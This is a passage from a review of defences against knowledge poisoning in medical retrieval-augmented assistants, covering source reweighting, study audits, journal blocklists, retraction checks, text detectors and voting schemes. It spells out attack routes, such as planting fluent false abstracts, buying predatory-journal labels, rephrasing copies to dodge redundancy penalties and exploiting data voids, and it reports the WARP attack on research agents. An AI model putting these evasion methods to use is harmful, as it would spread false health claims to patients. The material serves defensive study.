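Reweighting is gentler because a weak source can still appear when nothing better exists. Labels need the fewest resources, but they only help if the model uses them, and some models don't. An audit needs more resources because it runs for every question, but it can use information that arrived after indexing, such as a retraction from the same morning.

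### Multiplying by reliability

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested about the simplest form of reweighting. They multiply a document's similarity to the question by a fixed value for its type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here q is the question, d is the document, and λ(s) is the reliability of source type s, with a maximum of 1. Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, and the corpus contains a clinical guideline and a planted page stating that the combination is safe. The numbers in this example are invented.

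| Document | Similarity | Reliability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Planted text with a blog's label | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| The same text with a journal's label | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The planted page would rank above the guideline on similarity alone. It falls well below the guideline when it is labeled as a blog, but ranks above it again once the attacker pays a predatory journal to print the same text. Any reliability value above 0.78 (0.70 divided by 0.90) would put the planted text ahead.

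The values in the paper make this problem slightly worse. Peer-reviewed articles get 0.95 and government sources 0.90, so a predatory journal article that the system takes for peer-reviewed would outweigh a health ministry's guideline. Blogs get 0.50, user-generated pages 0.40 and AI-generated ones 0.30. Preprints have no category of their own. The researchers chose the values by judgement and don't claim they are the best.

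The researchers tried the method on 120 health documents, ten of them false and closely matched to the test questions. For each of ten questions, on subjects such as vaccine safety and drug interactions, the system took the 15 most similar documents and re-ranked them. Precision in the top five, meaning the share of those documents that the researchers had marked as relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. They marked relevance by topic, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the documents were true.

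The method was much less effective against the planted documents, which took 16 of the 50 available places before reweighting and 14 after. In the paper's table, results improved on four questions, stayed the same on four and worsened on two, and every question still had at least one planted document in its top five.

That is a poor result, because every planted document in the main test was honestly labelled "user-generated" or "AI-generated", which made it easier to filter out. These labels had a value of 0.40 or less, against 0.95 for peer-reviewed documents, so a planted document had to be at least 2.4 times as similar to the question as a peer-reviewed one to outrank it. The planted documents that survived probably had few relevant competitors among the 15 candidates. But the test used only ten questions, so the change from 16 to 14 could easily be chance, and the researchers call the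 results exploratory.

The researchers also tested planted documents with falsely high labels and found them harder to suppress. They accept that an attacker who knows about the reliability values could avoid the penalty altogether.

One optional step might even help an attacker. It raises a document's reliability score according to the scores of its three nearest neighbours in the index. Suppose an AI-generated page (0.30) sits beside three peer-reviewed articles (0.95), each with a similarity of 0.8 to it. The formula adds 0.1 × 3 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.23, so the page rises to 0.53, while the peer-reviewed articles can gain at most 0.05 because scores are capped at 1. An attacker could therefore raise a page's score by closely imitating good articles. The step had little effect on this small corpus, but it seems a bad idea for a large one that outsiders can add to.

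In a data void, whether reweighting is enough depends on the reliability assigned to the honest pages. For the newly launched herbal extract, the planted page scores 0.74 and the fifth-best honest page scores 0.38. A reliability of 0.5 cuts the planted page's score to 0.37. If all the honest pages have full reliability, the planted page just misses the top five, and the model receives only pages that never mention the extract. Ideally it would then respond that it has no information about the extract. But if the fifth honest page is a news story with a reliability of 0.75, its score drops to 0.285, and the planted page enters the top five as the only page about the extract.

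### Judging the study as well as the source

A fixed value for "peer-reviewed" treats a careful trial and a careless one alike. Two medical systems look more closely at each study.

*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ranks articles by imitating a meta-analysis. The system retrieves 15 articles from PubMed and scores each one from 1 to 7 for its publication type, plus up to one point for being recent. A language model then answers three questions about each study's methods, and the answers adjust the score.

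The next step looks for articles that disagree with the rest. For each possible answer to the question, a model marks every article as supporting it, opposing it or irrelevant. The system then calculates how much of the disagreement would disappear without article i:

Δᵢ = (τ² − τ²₋ᵢ) / τ²

Here τ² is a standard measure of how much studies differ beyond chance, and τ²₋ᵢ is the same measure without article i. If Δᵢ exceeds a set limit, the system drops the article unless its reliability score is high enough. Finally, a model compares the patient in the question with the people, treatments and outcomes in each study.

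This filtering would probably remove a single false article that contradicts 14 honest ones, because it would stand out. But an attacker could exploit the exception for reliable articles by calling an invented study a blinded, randomised trial. And if planted articles outnumber honest ones, the honest ones look like the outliers.

Sun and colleagues didn't test any of that. They used medical exam-style questions and planted nothing in the corpus. On 300 questions, the small model Llama 3 8B got 44.0% right with META-RAG, 38.7% with no articles and 32.6% with retrieved articles chosen at random. The paper's headline gain of up to 11.4 points matches the gain over random choice, while the gain over no articles was 5.3 points.

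The gains were smaller in a test on 5,000 questions. Qwen2.5-32B scored 64.3% with META-RAG and 62.1% without any articles, while a much smaller Qwen model did better without articles. META-RAG's ranking seems to select better articles than the models did, but the test covered only ordinary research, not planted documents.

Mohole, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIRAG*, examine the methods in more detail. A language model goes through 11 checks for each paper and marks each as a pass, a fail or uncertain. It looks, for instance, at whether the numbers of participants agree across the paper, how the researchers handled missing data, and whether they worked out beforehand how many people they needed. The paper's quality is its average mark on the checks that apply to that kind of study, with 1 for a pass, 0.5 for uncertain and 0 for a fail. Its weight as evidence also depends on how much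 it repeats:

contribution = quality × (1 − redundancy)

Suppose VERIRAG gives a planted paper and three near-copies a quality of 0.9 each, and gives each copy a redundancy of 0.95. The original contributes 0.9 and each copy only 0.045, so the four total 1.035, just 15% more than the original alone. Bayes' rule would treat copies in roughly this way, while language models on their own tend to do the opposite. But VERIRAG measures redundancy by shared wording, so an attacker could avoid much of the penalty by having a model rephrase each copy.

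The system then weighs supporting papers against opposing ones and accepts the claim if the result passes a threshold, which is higher for bolder claims.

VERIRAG's test came closer to poisoning than META-RAG's. The team started with 40 retracted papers, had people draw claims from them, and asked two healthcare experts to judge which claims were valid. That left 100 claims, and adding later research brought the corpus to 200 papers. The systems judged every claim four times, each time with different evidence. With only the retracted papers available, VERIRAG's F1 score was 0.53, compared with 0.40 for the best competing method. With the refutations and later research but no retracted papers, VERIRAG scored 0.65 and the best competing method 0.53.

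Those scores look less impressive next to the 0.49 or so that a system would get by rejecting every claim. Only about one claim in 20 was valid, and the team averaged the F1 scores for valid and invalid claims, so rejecting everything would score about 0.98 on the invalid claims and 0 on the valid ones. VERIRAG beat that average in every round, while all four competing methods fell below it in the first two. The audit clearly helps, though it is far from reliable. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, VERIRAG scored between 0.25 and 0.40, and no competitor exceeded 0.18.

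One of VERIRAG's mistakes is relevant to planted documents. It accepted a claim in a retracted paper on blocked arteries that low oxygen caused inflammation in every type of plaque. The paper cited a figure in which the effect in early plaques wasn't statistically significant. VERIRAG missed this because it read the authors' description but didn't look at the figure.

No one wrote the 40 papers to pass an AI audit, so this wasn't a test of deliberate deception either. Some may have involved misconduct, but their authors had no reason to satisfy these 11 checks, whereas an attacker would. A model can write a convincing paragraph on missing data for a trial that never took place. The checks would still catch careless fakes, such as the second bixonimania preprint with its inconsistent participant numbers.

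The audit's accuracy is also uncertain. To validate it, Mohole and colleagues had two other language models review the results and measured how closely the two agreed. Their agreement was fairly good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect), but both models could be wrong in the same way.

### How far the journal lists agree

A filter that treats some journals differently from others needs a way to tell sound ones from predatory ones. The best-known blocklist came from Jeffrey Beall, an American librarian who took it offline in 2017. An anonymous academic now maintains a copy. The company Cabells sells access to a blocklist and an allowlist, and the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) is a free allowlist run largely by volunteers.

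Strinzel, Severin and colleagues (2019), in *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing*, compared all four lists as they stood in December 2018. The table shows how many journals each pair of lists shared.

| List and number of journals | Cabells blocklist | DOAJ | Cabells allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beall's list (1,404) | 234 | 41 | 1 |
| Cabells blocklist (10,671) | – | 37 | 0 |
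| DOAJ (12,357) | 37 | – | 980 |

Only 72 journals were on both a blocklist and an allowlist, though Cabells' allowlist alone had 11,057. Gaps in coverage were a bigger problem. Of the 1,404 journals on Beall's list, 1,170 were missing from Cabells' blocklist, so a developer who used only that blocklist would have let them through.

The lists disagree less than this suggests. Beall kept a separate list of publishers without naming all their journals, and it included 296 of the 473 publishers on Cabells' blocklist. The two allowlists shared so few journals partly because the DOAJ includes only open-access journals, while most journals on Cabells' allowlist charge for subscriptions.

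Cabells later told the team that its blocklist had contained errors. The corrected list was 347 journals shorter, and the number of contradictions fell from 72 to 61 (*Correction for Strinzel et al.*, 2022). One of the journals Cabells had listed by mistake was the *Journal of Men's Health*. Strinzel and colleagues couldn't repeat the comparison with newer data because Cabells' price had risen tenfold.

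Blocklists also miss many of the journals that Scopus, Elsevier's citation database, has dropped over concerns about what they publish. *Citations and metrics of journals discontinued from Scopus for publication concerns* reports that Beall's updated list covered 76.6% of 317 such journals, either by name or through the publisher, while Cabells' blocklist covered only 22.7%. Nine were still in the DOAJ. In *Predatory Medical Journals in Patent Literature*, Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid (2025) later reported on a much smaller sample of 26 medical journals that Scopus had dropped since 2020. Only eight were on the blocklists they checked, though those eight had published 29,609 papers.

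Not every journal that Scopus drops is predatory, so these figures aren't simply failure rates. Even so, 76.6% and 22.7% are very different rates for the same journals. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* also reports a difference between lists. When the people screening publications for a research funding system switched from Beall's list to Cabells, they found 120 fewer questionable journals.

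Indexing in MEDLINE may be a better sign of a journal's quality than any of these lists. *Predatory publications in evidence syntheses* reports that MEDLINE indexed only one of 459 journals from one predatory publisher. MEDLINE and two other databases together indexed ten, nine of which had belonged to reputable scientific organisations before the publisher bought them. An attacker could exploit such purchases, because a journal may stay indexed for a while after its new owner stops checking papers.

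PubMed, which covers more than MEDLINE, gives much less protection. Richtig, Berger and colleagues (2023) expanded Beall's list to include the journals of each publisher on it. They found 1,139 of those journals in PubMed, 224 in the DOAJ and 50 in Web of Science. Their data are from 2018, and Beall's choices were controversial. For example, he listed Frontiers, a large publisher that many researchers consider legitimate.

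Newer lists haven't resolved the disagreement. In *Predatory publishing lists*, Kakamad, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten blocklists, which ranged from 24 journals to 29,020. Six give no update frequency, and only one includes a clear explanation of how a journal can be removed. Four drew mainly on Beall's work, so agreement among them may only reflect his judgments. Kakamad's team praises Kscien's List as the only one with daily updates and sting operations, but some of the team work for the organisation that runs it.

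Even a perfect list of journals would assess journals, not individual papers. Strinzel and colleagues sorted the criteria used by journal lists by subject and found that only 8–21% concerned peer review. The rest covered things like marketing, websites and published policies, which generative AI now makes easy to imitate. Hijacked journals could also get past a filter based on these lists, because they use a real journal's title and ISSN.

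*Estimating the predictability of questionable open-access journals* (Zhuang, Liang and Acuna, 2025) describes software trained to identify questionable journals from their websites and publication records. According to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect predatory journals*, it flagged 1,437 journals, of which the researchers considered 1,092 questionable, and missed around 1,780 other questionable journals. About three in four flags were right, but the software found fewer than two in five of the questionable journals. Acuna recommends using it to narrow the list before people decide.

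ChatGPT did worse in an early test, calling about 30% of known hijacked journals reputable when given their web addresses (Dadkhah, Oermann and colleagues, 2023, *Diagnosis Unreliability of ChatGPT for Journal Evaluation*). It also wrongly recommended predatory journals or publishers in 28% of its answers about them. The test is more than three years old, and ChatGPT can now look up warnings online, so its current error rate could be very different.

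### Which preprints have become journal articles

Preprints should be easier to label, because the people who run a preprint server know that the papers they post are preprints. Crossref also records preprints under a separate document type, "posted content". An assistant that reads the Crossref record can identify a preprint, unless someone has uploaded the same text elsewhere under another type.

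It is harder to find out what happened to the preprint afterwards. bioRxiv and medRxiv try to link each preprint to its journal version. *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links* describes how medRxiv's staff look for a likely match and ask the authors to confirm it, while bioRxiv uses scripts to search PubMed and Crossref for similar titles and authors. These methods can fail when the authors change the title.

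Estimates of how often preprint servers fail to link preprints to their published versions vary widely. Badalova, Sienkiewicz and Mayr (2026), in *PreprintToPaper dataset*, examined 145,517 bioRxiv preprints and found about 19,000 (13%) that had probably appeared in a journal without the server recording it. They counted a preprint and a journal article as a probable match if their titles were at least 75% similar, so some of those matches will be wrong. Earlier studies they cite found missing links for 7.6% of 12,788 bioRxiv preprints and 37.5% of a sample of 120.

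Whether a preprint appears to have been published in a journal also depends on which record an assistant consults. In *Pre2Pub*, a study of preprints from 2019 to 2021, Crossref had fewer links between preprints and articles than the servers' own records in every category. Crossref's *Discovering relationships between preprints and journal articles* reports that "a significant number" of these links are missing. At one point, 562,225 preprints and similar documents in Crossref linked to a journal article, but only 137,837 articles linked back to a preprint.

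Many preprints have no link to a journal article because no journal ever published them. Among preprints at least two years old, 74% at medRxiv, 73% at bioRxiv and 45% at Research Square had a link, according to *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences*. A filter can't determine from a missing link whether a journal rejected the paper, the authors never submitted it, or the server failed to match it to the published version.

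A missing link between a preprint and its published version usually doesn't let planted documents through. The filter treats a reviewed paper as unreviewed, so the user may miss some good evidence but isn't given a false claim. However, if a journal retracts the published version and nothing links it to the preprint, an assistant can keep using the preprint.

### Retraction as the easiest test

Retracted papers should be the easiest for a provenance filter to exclude, because journals have already announced that people shouldn't rely on them. Nobody has to judge whether a journal is predatory or a trial well designed. Crossref distributes Retraction Watch's public database of retractions, and PubMed also marks retracted papers.

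In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (May 2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues at the Medical University of Graz in Austria tested whether free AI tools use this information. They picked 15 retracted articles, 13 of them medical. Ten were the most cited retracted papers on record, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism. The other five were the most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025.

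The researchers asked each tool five questions about each article, and asked every question twice. They asked for an overview of research on the article's keywords, a list of relevant papers, and a summary of the article by name. Then they asked whether the article had been retracted, and why. Calling a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" didn't count as saying it was retracted.

They collected the answers between June and September 2025 from ChatGPT 4 and 5, Microsoft Copilot 3.0, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.5, SciSpace 1.5.1, and the July 2025 versions of Perplexity, ScienceOS and Consensus.

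| Tool | Articles with all five answers right (of 15) | Retracted articles in overviews without a warning (of 15) | Questions marked differently the second time (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
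| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The last three tools are made for research, and none of them answered all five questions correctly for any article. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on their own databases and don't update them often enough from sources like PubMed, although the study couldn't establish the cause. Their scores of zero may exaggerate the difference between these tools and the general chatbots. A tool that answers only from research papers may be unable to explain why a journal retracted one, which would make it fail the whole set of five questions for that article.

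The overviews are more relevant to patients and doctors, who rarely ask whether a particular paper has been retracted. SciSpace included eight of the 15 articles without a warning, and even Copilot, which did best here, included two. But a low number doesn't show that a tool detected the retractions, since the tool may not have found the articles. The team later ran a comparison with articles that hadn't been retracted, and the tools found them in up to 90% of cases. The tools had changed versions by then, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

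ChatGPT may also have had a small advantage, because the team used ChatGPT 4 to choose the keywords.

The team analysed OpenEvidence separately because it covers only health research and had data on just some of the articles. The abstract describes OpenEvidence's topic overviews as strong but its accuracy in identifying retracted articles as low, and gives no figures. Detailed results on that accuracy would be especially useful because so many doctors use the service.

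The tools were free versions from the summer of 2025, and most of the models behind them are now several generations old. Fifteen articles are also too few to rank the tools reliably. The study is still a useful warning, because developers could have checked every reference against a public list of retractions, and at least some evidently hadn't. The same tools probably handle a much less certain label, such as "predatory", no better. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking references against Crossref or PubMed before an answer reaches the user, which seems easy enough for every medical assistant to do.

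A retraction check can't help until a journal retracts the paper. *Cureus* took 16 months to retract the article that cited bixonimania, and until then the article would have passed the filter as a peer-reviewed paper with no retraction notice. A predatory journal has little reason to retract a paper once the author has paid.

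## Can planted text be detected or outvoted?

Other defences don't depend on who published a document. Some check the text for signs of manipulation, and others compare the retrieved documents and use the answer that most of them support.

### Looking for strange text

The oldest kind of detector looks for unnatural wording. A language model gives each word in a document a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity summarises how surprising the whole text is:

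perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words))

Here N is the number of words. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter can remove any text whose perplexity is above a chosen limit.

A perplexity filter can catch attacks in which a program picks words for their effect on the retriever. In the 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested one on AgentPoison, which uses a computer-optimised string of words to make a system refuse questions. The filter cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 40% on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. The basic version of *PoisonedRAG*, whose false claims come from a language model and read normally, succeeded 81% of the time with or without the filter.

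A planted abstract in good clinical style should be just as hard to detect. Language models write by choosing likely words, so another model assigns the text a high probability, and medical abstracts are already full of stock phrases. "Ibuprofen was well tolerated in patients taking lisinopril" is as fluent as a warning against the combination. An honest forum post full of typing errors would probably get a lower probability, so a filter strict enough to remove the abstract would remove the post too.

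Another detector in the benchmark checks whether a document's embedding vector is abnormally long, because some attacks lengthen the vector to raise the document's retrieval score. On Natural Questions, this detector removed no honest texts but missed at least 90% of the planted texts in every attack that aimed for a specific wrong answer. That isn't surprising, since the benchmark's retriever used cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length.

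### Looking for texts that match too well

A planted text may also stand out because it fits the question too closely. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from August 2025, builds a filter called FilterRAG on this idea. A small language model answers the question from each retrieved text separately. Software then counts the words in the text that resemble those in the question or the answer:

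density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the text

FilterRAG discards any text with a density of 0.2 or more. With GPT-4o writing the answers, this cut *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate from 83–93% to 3–9% on three sets of general questions. Accuracy recovered to 77–84%, compared with 83–91% when nothing was planted. The team attributes the remaining gap mainly to genuine texts discarded by mistake. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, a stricter limit of 0.1 reduced attack success from 9% to 5%, but accuracy fell from 84% to 62%.

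The test was also artificial. The filter received four texts per question, two planted and two honest, and all the planted ones came from the kind of attack it was designed to catch. In medicine, it could easily reject honest texts and accept planted ones. For example, it might reject a hospital leaflet titled "Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril?" because every sentence names both drugs, but accept a long planted article that states its false conclusion once.

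Xian and colleagues tested their detector on medical text. The developer first collects trusted documents related to the questions that need protection. The detector then measures how far a new document's embedding lies from this collection, using a statistic called the Mahalanobis distance:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new embedding, μ is the average of the trusted embeddings, and Σ describes how their values vary together. The distance takes account of unusual combinations of values. For a man, a height of 1.95 metres isn't especially odd, and neither is a weight of 55 kilograms, but having both is. The detector found nearly all the planted documents in almost every medical test, and over 95% of those from *PoisonedRAG*.

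That is the best detection result on medical text here, but relying on it has two problems. The team set the limit so that 5% of the trusted documents would fail. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 new documents, ten of them planted. Even if the detector flagged all ten, it would also flag about 500 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the flagged documents would be legitimate.

Xian's team made its planted documents by attaching false or irrelevant material to the question itself, which helps explain why they looked so unlike textbook passages. A false abstract that never repeats the question would probably look much more like the trusted documents and so be harder to detect. For a newly launched herbal extract, there may be no trusted documents to compare the abstract with.

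### How seven defences compared

The benchmark tested five other defences besides the perplexity and vector-length filters:

- Paraphrasing rewords the question before the search.
- InstructRAG makes the model explain how the retrieved texts support its answer, and tells it to use its own knowledge if they don't help.
- AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows and combine this with the retrieved texts.
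- RobustRAG answers from each text separately and combines the answers.
- TrustRAG groups similar texts into clusters, removes suspicious ones, and lets the model use its own knowledge alongside whatever is left.

The table shows how they did against CorruptRAG-AK on Natural Questions, first with the original corpus and then with five correct texts added per question. With no attack, the system answered 82% of the questions correctly on the original corpus and 98% on the expanded one.

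| Defence | Attack success, original corpus | Correct answers | Attack success, correct texts added | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 4% | 50% | 36% |
| Perplexity filter | 89% | 4% | 47% | 37% |
| Vector-length filter | 89% | 4% | 47% | 37% |
| Paraphrasing | 83% | 4% | 42% | 36% |
| AstuteRAG | 69% | 23% | 31% | 70% |
| InstructRAG | 62% | 37% | 29% | 71% |
| RobustRAG | 26% | 46% | 8% | 72% |
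| TrustRAG | 4% | 70% | 5% | 71% |

TrustRAG stopped by far the most attacks on the original corpus, but it did so by discarding a lot of good evidence. Across the seven attacks that aimed for a specific wrong answer, it removed 1–10% of the honest texts from the original corpus and 78–98% from the expanded one. The lower figures aren't very reassuring, because most of the retrieved texts were planted, which left few honest ones to remove. Zhang and colleagues found that TrustRAG often discarded every retrieved text, even when all of them were honest. The model then had to answer from memory, which probably explains why its accuracy hardly changed when the team added correct texts.

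The honest texts in the expanded corpus all answered the same question in similar words, so they looked much like a coordinated campaign. Real health advice can look coordinated too, for instance when several agencies publish the same warning about a drug.

Defences can also lower accuracy when an attack fails. In one test on SQuAD, with 30 correct texts added per question, planted texts made up only about 1% of the retrieved texts. The undefended system answered 96% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% with RobustRAG and 51% with TrustRAG. An operator who expects few attacks might reasonably decide that TrustRAG does more harm than good.

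A separate model can also check the retrieved texts. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2026) describes RAGForensics, a system in which a language model judges and filters these texts over several rounds. This could catch a fluent falsehood that tests of wording would miss. But *PRA-RAG* also notes that defences based on a model's own knowledge, such as AstuteRAG and TrustRAG, become less effective when the model knows too little to recognise the false text. A claim about a new herbal extract would be one example.

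### Letting each document vote

A model normally reads all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can affect how it uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question separately from each passage, or say that it doesn't know. For a multiple-choice question, RobustRAG then chooses the most common answer.

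Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. The model then writes a final answer from the most frequent keywords, without seeing the passages again. A second version combines word-by-word predictions instead of keywords. With one planted passage in ten, false-information attacks succeeded in up to 86% of cases without RobustRAG and at most 15% with it, though RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

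Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, and the assistant retrieves ten documents, three of them planted. If the other seven all warn against the combination, the warning wins seven votes to three. The table compares this with two less favourable cases.

| Case | Honest documents with the right answer | Honest documents with no answer | Planted documents | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
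| Ten documents, all relevant | 7 | 0 | 3 | Right answer |
| Ten documents, few relevant | 2 | 5 | 3 | False answer |
| Data void, two documents | 0 | 0 | 2 | False answer |

The middle case may be common. Medical experts who checked the passages that one system retrieved judged only 22% of them relevant. At that rate, seven honest documents would contribute one or two votes, while an attacker can make every planted document answer the question.

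In the data void, both documents about the herbal extract come from its seller, so the false answer wins unanimously. RobustRAG's keyword method also requires fewer votes when there are fewer answers. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in a fifth of the answers or in three of them, whichever was fewer, so with two answers one appearance was enough. A developer could require at least three votes before the assistant gives an answer, but the seller could then publish a third page.

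### What a certificate promises

RobustRAG was the first defence against this kind of attack with a certified guarantee, which is a proof that an attacker who controls up to a stated number of passages can't lower the quality of an answer below a certain level. The guarantee holds whatever those passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

For a majority vote, the proof is simple. Count only the honest passages that remain after the attack. The result is safe if

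votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > number of planted passages

Three planted documents cannot outvote seven honest ones that all give the same answer, because the margin is seven. If the honest documents split four to one and two give no answer, the margin is only three, and the planted documents could force a four–four tie by adding three votes to the minority answer.

Using RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues could certify correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions when one passage in ten was planted. For questions with short written answers, they could certify between 26% and 38%, depending on the model, the question set and the version of RobustRAG. In a further test on short answers, they could certify none when five of the ten passages were planted.

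The guarantee holds only if the limit is right. The team assumes that search engines will keep most planted pages out of the top results, which is reasonable for a popular question but not for a data void. The team also calculates the certificates on test questions with known answers and clean passages. A live assistant has neither, so it can't tell a patient that an answer is certified.

Later methods are designed to lose less information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the documents in that group together, which works better for longer answers than using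 a list of keywords.

Their main guarantee covers cases in which at most a fifth of the documents are planted, so it wouldn't cover three out of ten. The limit would rise to just under half if the contradiction checker never made a mistake, but the one Shen and colleagues used scored about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. The proof also shows only that the chance of keeping a planted document becomes very small as the number of documents grows, so it gives less assurance when there are only ten.

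It also assumes that a planted document will contradict the honest ones, which a page about an obscure supplement may not do.

*PRA-RAG*, from July 2026, compares groups of documents. It forms every possible subset of a chosen size, represents each subset by its embeddings, and looks for the tightest cluster containing more than half of them. The subset at the centre supplies the information for the answer. For honest subsets to be in the majority, the method needs

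C(K − e, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where K is the number of documents, e is the number planted, n is the subset size, and C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n documents from K. With three planted documents out of ten, only 21 of the 45 possible pairs are entirely honest, and only 35 of the 120 possible groups of three. Both are less than half, so a seven-to-three majority of documents isn't enough.

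On MS MARCO with 20% of the retrieved texts planted, PRA-RAG reduced attack success to 1% and kept accuracy at 71%. Its certificate is weaker than RobustRAG's because it only limits how far planted texts can shift the combined embedding and doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Tan and colleagues say they don't assume strict separation between the embeddings of genuine and planted texts, but they later use a separability assumption to argue that the chosen centre lies among the genuine ones.

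### Medical evidence is not a vote

A majority of documents can be wrong even when nobody has planted any. Suppose nine trials with 50 patients each find that a drug works, and then a trial with 10,000 patients finds that it doesn't. A vote favours the drug by nine to one. A meta-analysis that weighted each trial by its number of patients, a rough guide to precision, would give the large trial 96% of the weight. ReliabilityRAG would probably discard the large trial because it contradicts the other nine.

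Weighting the votes can reduce this problem. For larger collections, Shen and colleagues propose sampling documents according to a reliability score, which could be a page's importance in the web's network of links, a paper's citation count, or a score learned by another model. The first two are poor measures of medical evidence. A newly published trial has no citations, and Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper on the MMR vaccine has many. VERIRAG, which audits studies' methods, is better suited to medicine because it weighs papers for and against a claim by their quality.

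But weighting papers by quality gives attackers a new opportunity. If ten papers count equally, a planted one has 10% of the influence, even if it claims to have studied 10,000 patients. Weighting by sample size would give the same paper 96%. Meta-analyses that included the withdrawn ivermectin preprint had a similar problem. A system that gives more weight to large trials therefore needs a way to confirm that they took place, which it can't do from the text alone.

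## What is lost when an assistant may use only trusted sources?

Since an assistant can't confirm from a paper's text alone that the reported trial took place, a developer may choose in advance which sources it can read. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system that searches only the guidelines of NICE, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. A supplement seller can't add a page to those guidelines, but the system also has no source for subjects that NICE hasn't covered.

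### Blocking pages that anyone can edit

A team at Cornell Tech tried to measure how much this restriction protects an assistant and how much is lost. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested their attack, WARP, which adds a short text to an existing page. Three open-source research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), using GPT-4o-mini and Google results, answered 176 questions on 11 topics, including cancelling a broadband contract, choosing antivirus software and losing weight with supplements. The software added the false text to a page only after the search engine had returned that page, so the team put nothing on the live web.

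Sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved. The agents often retrieved the same few pages for differently worded questions. In one test, the team added about 130 words to three full pages per topic. When an agent retrieved at least one of these pages, its report named the invented product 30–53% of the time, although the planted text was less than 4% of what the agent retrieved.

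The paper's results show that these figures are mention rates for three poisoned pages per topic, although its abstract describes them as citation rates for a whole poisoned forum. The rate was 18–31% across all reports, including those where the agent never came across a poisoned page. In another test, the team poisoned whole forums, but the agents saw only short search snippets. The invented product appeared in 20–51% of all reports in that test.

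The two supplement topics were hard to attack because hardly any user-written pages appeared repeatedly in the search results. The team suggests that health authorities' websites dominate those searches. But after an early version of the paper came out, moderators of supplement forums reported that people were already trying such manipulation. The team then wrote 460 questions based on real Reddit posts, mostly about substances with little evidence behind them. Co-STORM named an invented compound in 10% of its reports.

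Blocking eight user-content sites stopped the attack and barely lowered the measured quality of the reports. Co-STORM read an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. An automated judge scored the reports out of five for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. That drop barely supports the abstract's claim that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports". The team argues that the score mainly reflects how well GPT-4o-mini writes and could miss the loss of first-hand accounts. That is a fair point, but it leaves the size of the loss unknown. The team tested blocking on only one of the three agents.

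Two lighter defences failed. Planted snippets were more fluent than genuine user posts, so a filter for strange wording would have removed the genuine posts first. The best of three such detectors scored 0.675, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking the finished reports didn't work either, because a poisoned report differed less from its own clean version than two clean reports on the same topic differed from each other. Having a language model check every user-written snippet would increase model calls by only 7–11%, but the team didn't test how many planted texts it would catch.

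When an assistant blocks forums, users mainly lose access to other patients' experiences. A guideline can list a drug's side effects, but it rarely describes how people cope with them at work. In one unpoisoned report, Co-STORM wrote that about 64% of a drug's users on a review site had a positive experience and 19% found it less effective. In the poisoned version, some of that 19% had supposedly switched to the invented compound and done better, and a reader would have no way to tell that these patients didn't exist.

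### Waiting for the journal version

Excluding preprints delays an assistant's access to new findings. The best-known example is dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. In June 2020, the UK's RECOVERY trial found that it reduced deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19 who needed oxygen or a ventilator.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | The RECOVERY team announces the result |
| 22 June | The preprint appears on medRxiv |
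| 17 July | *The New England Journal of Medicine* publishes the paper |

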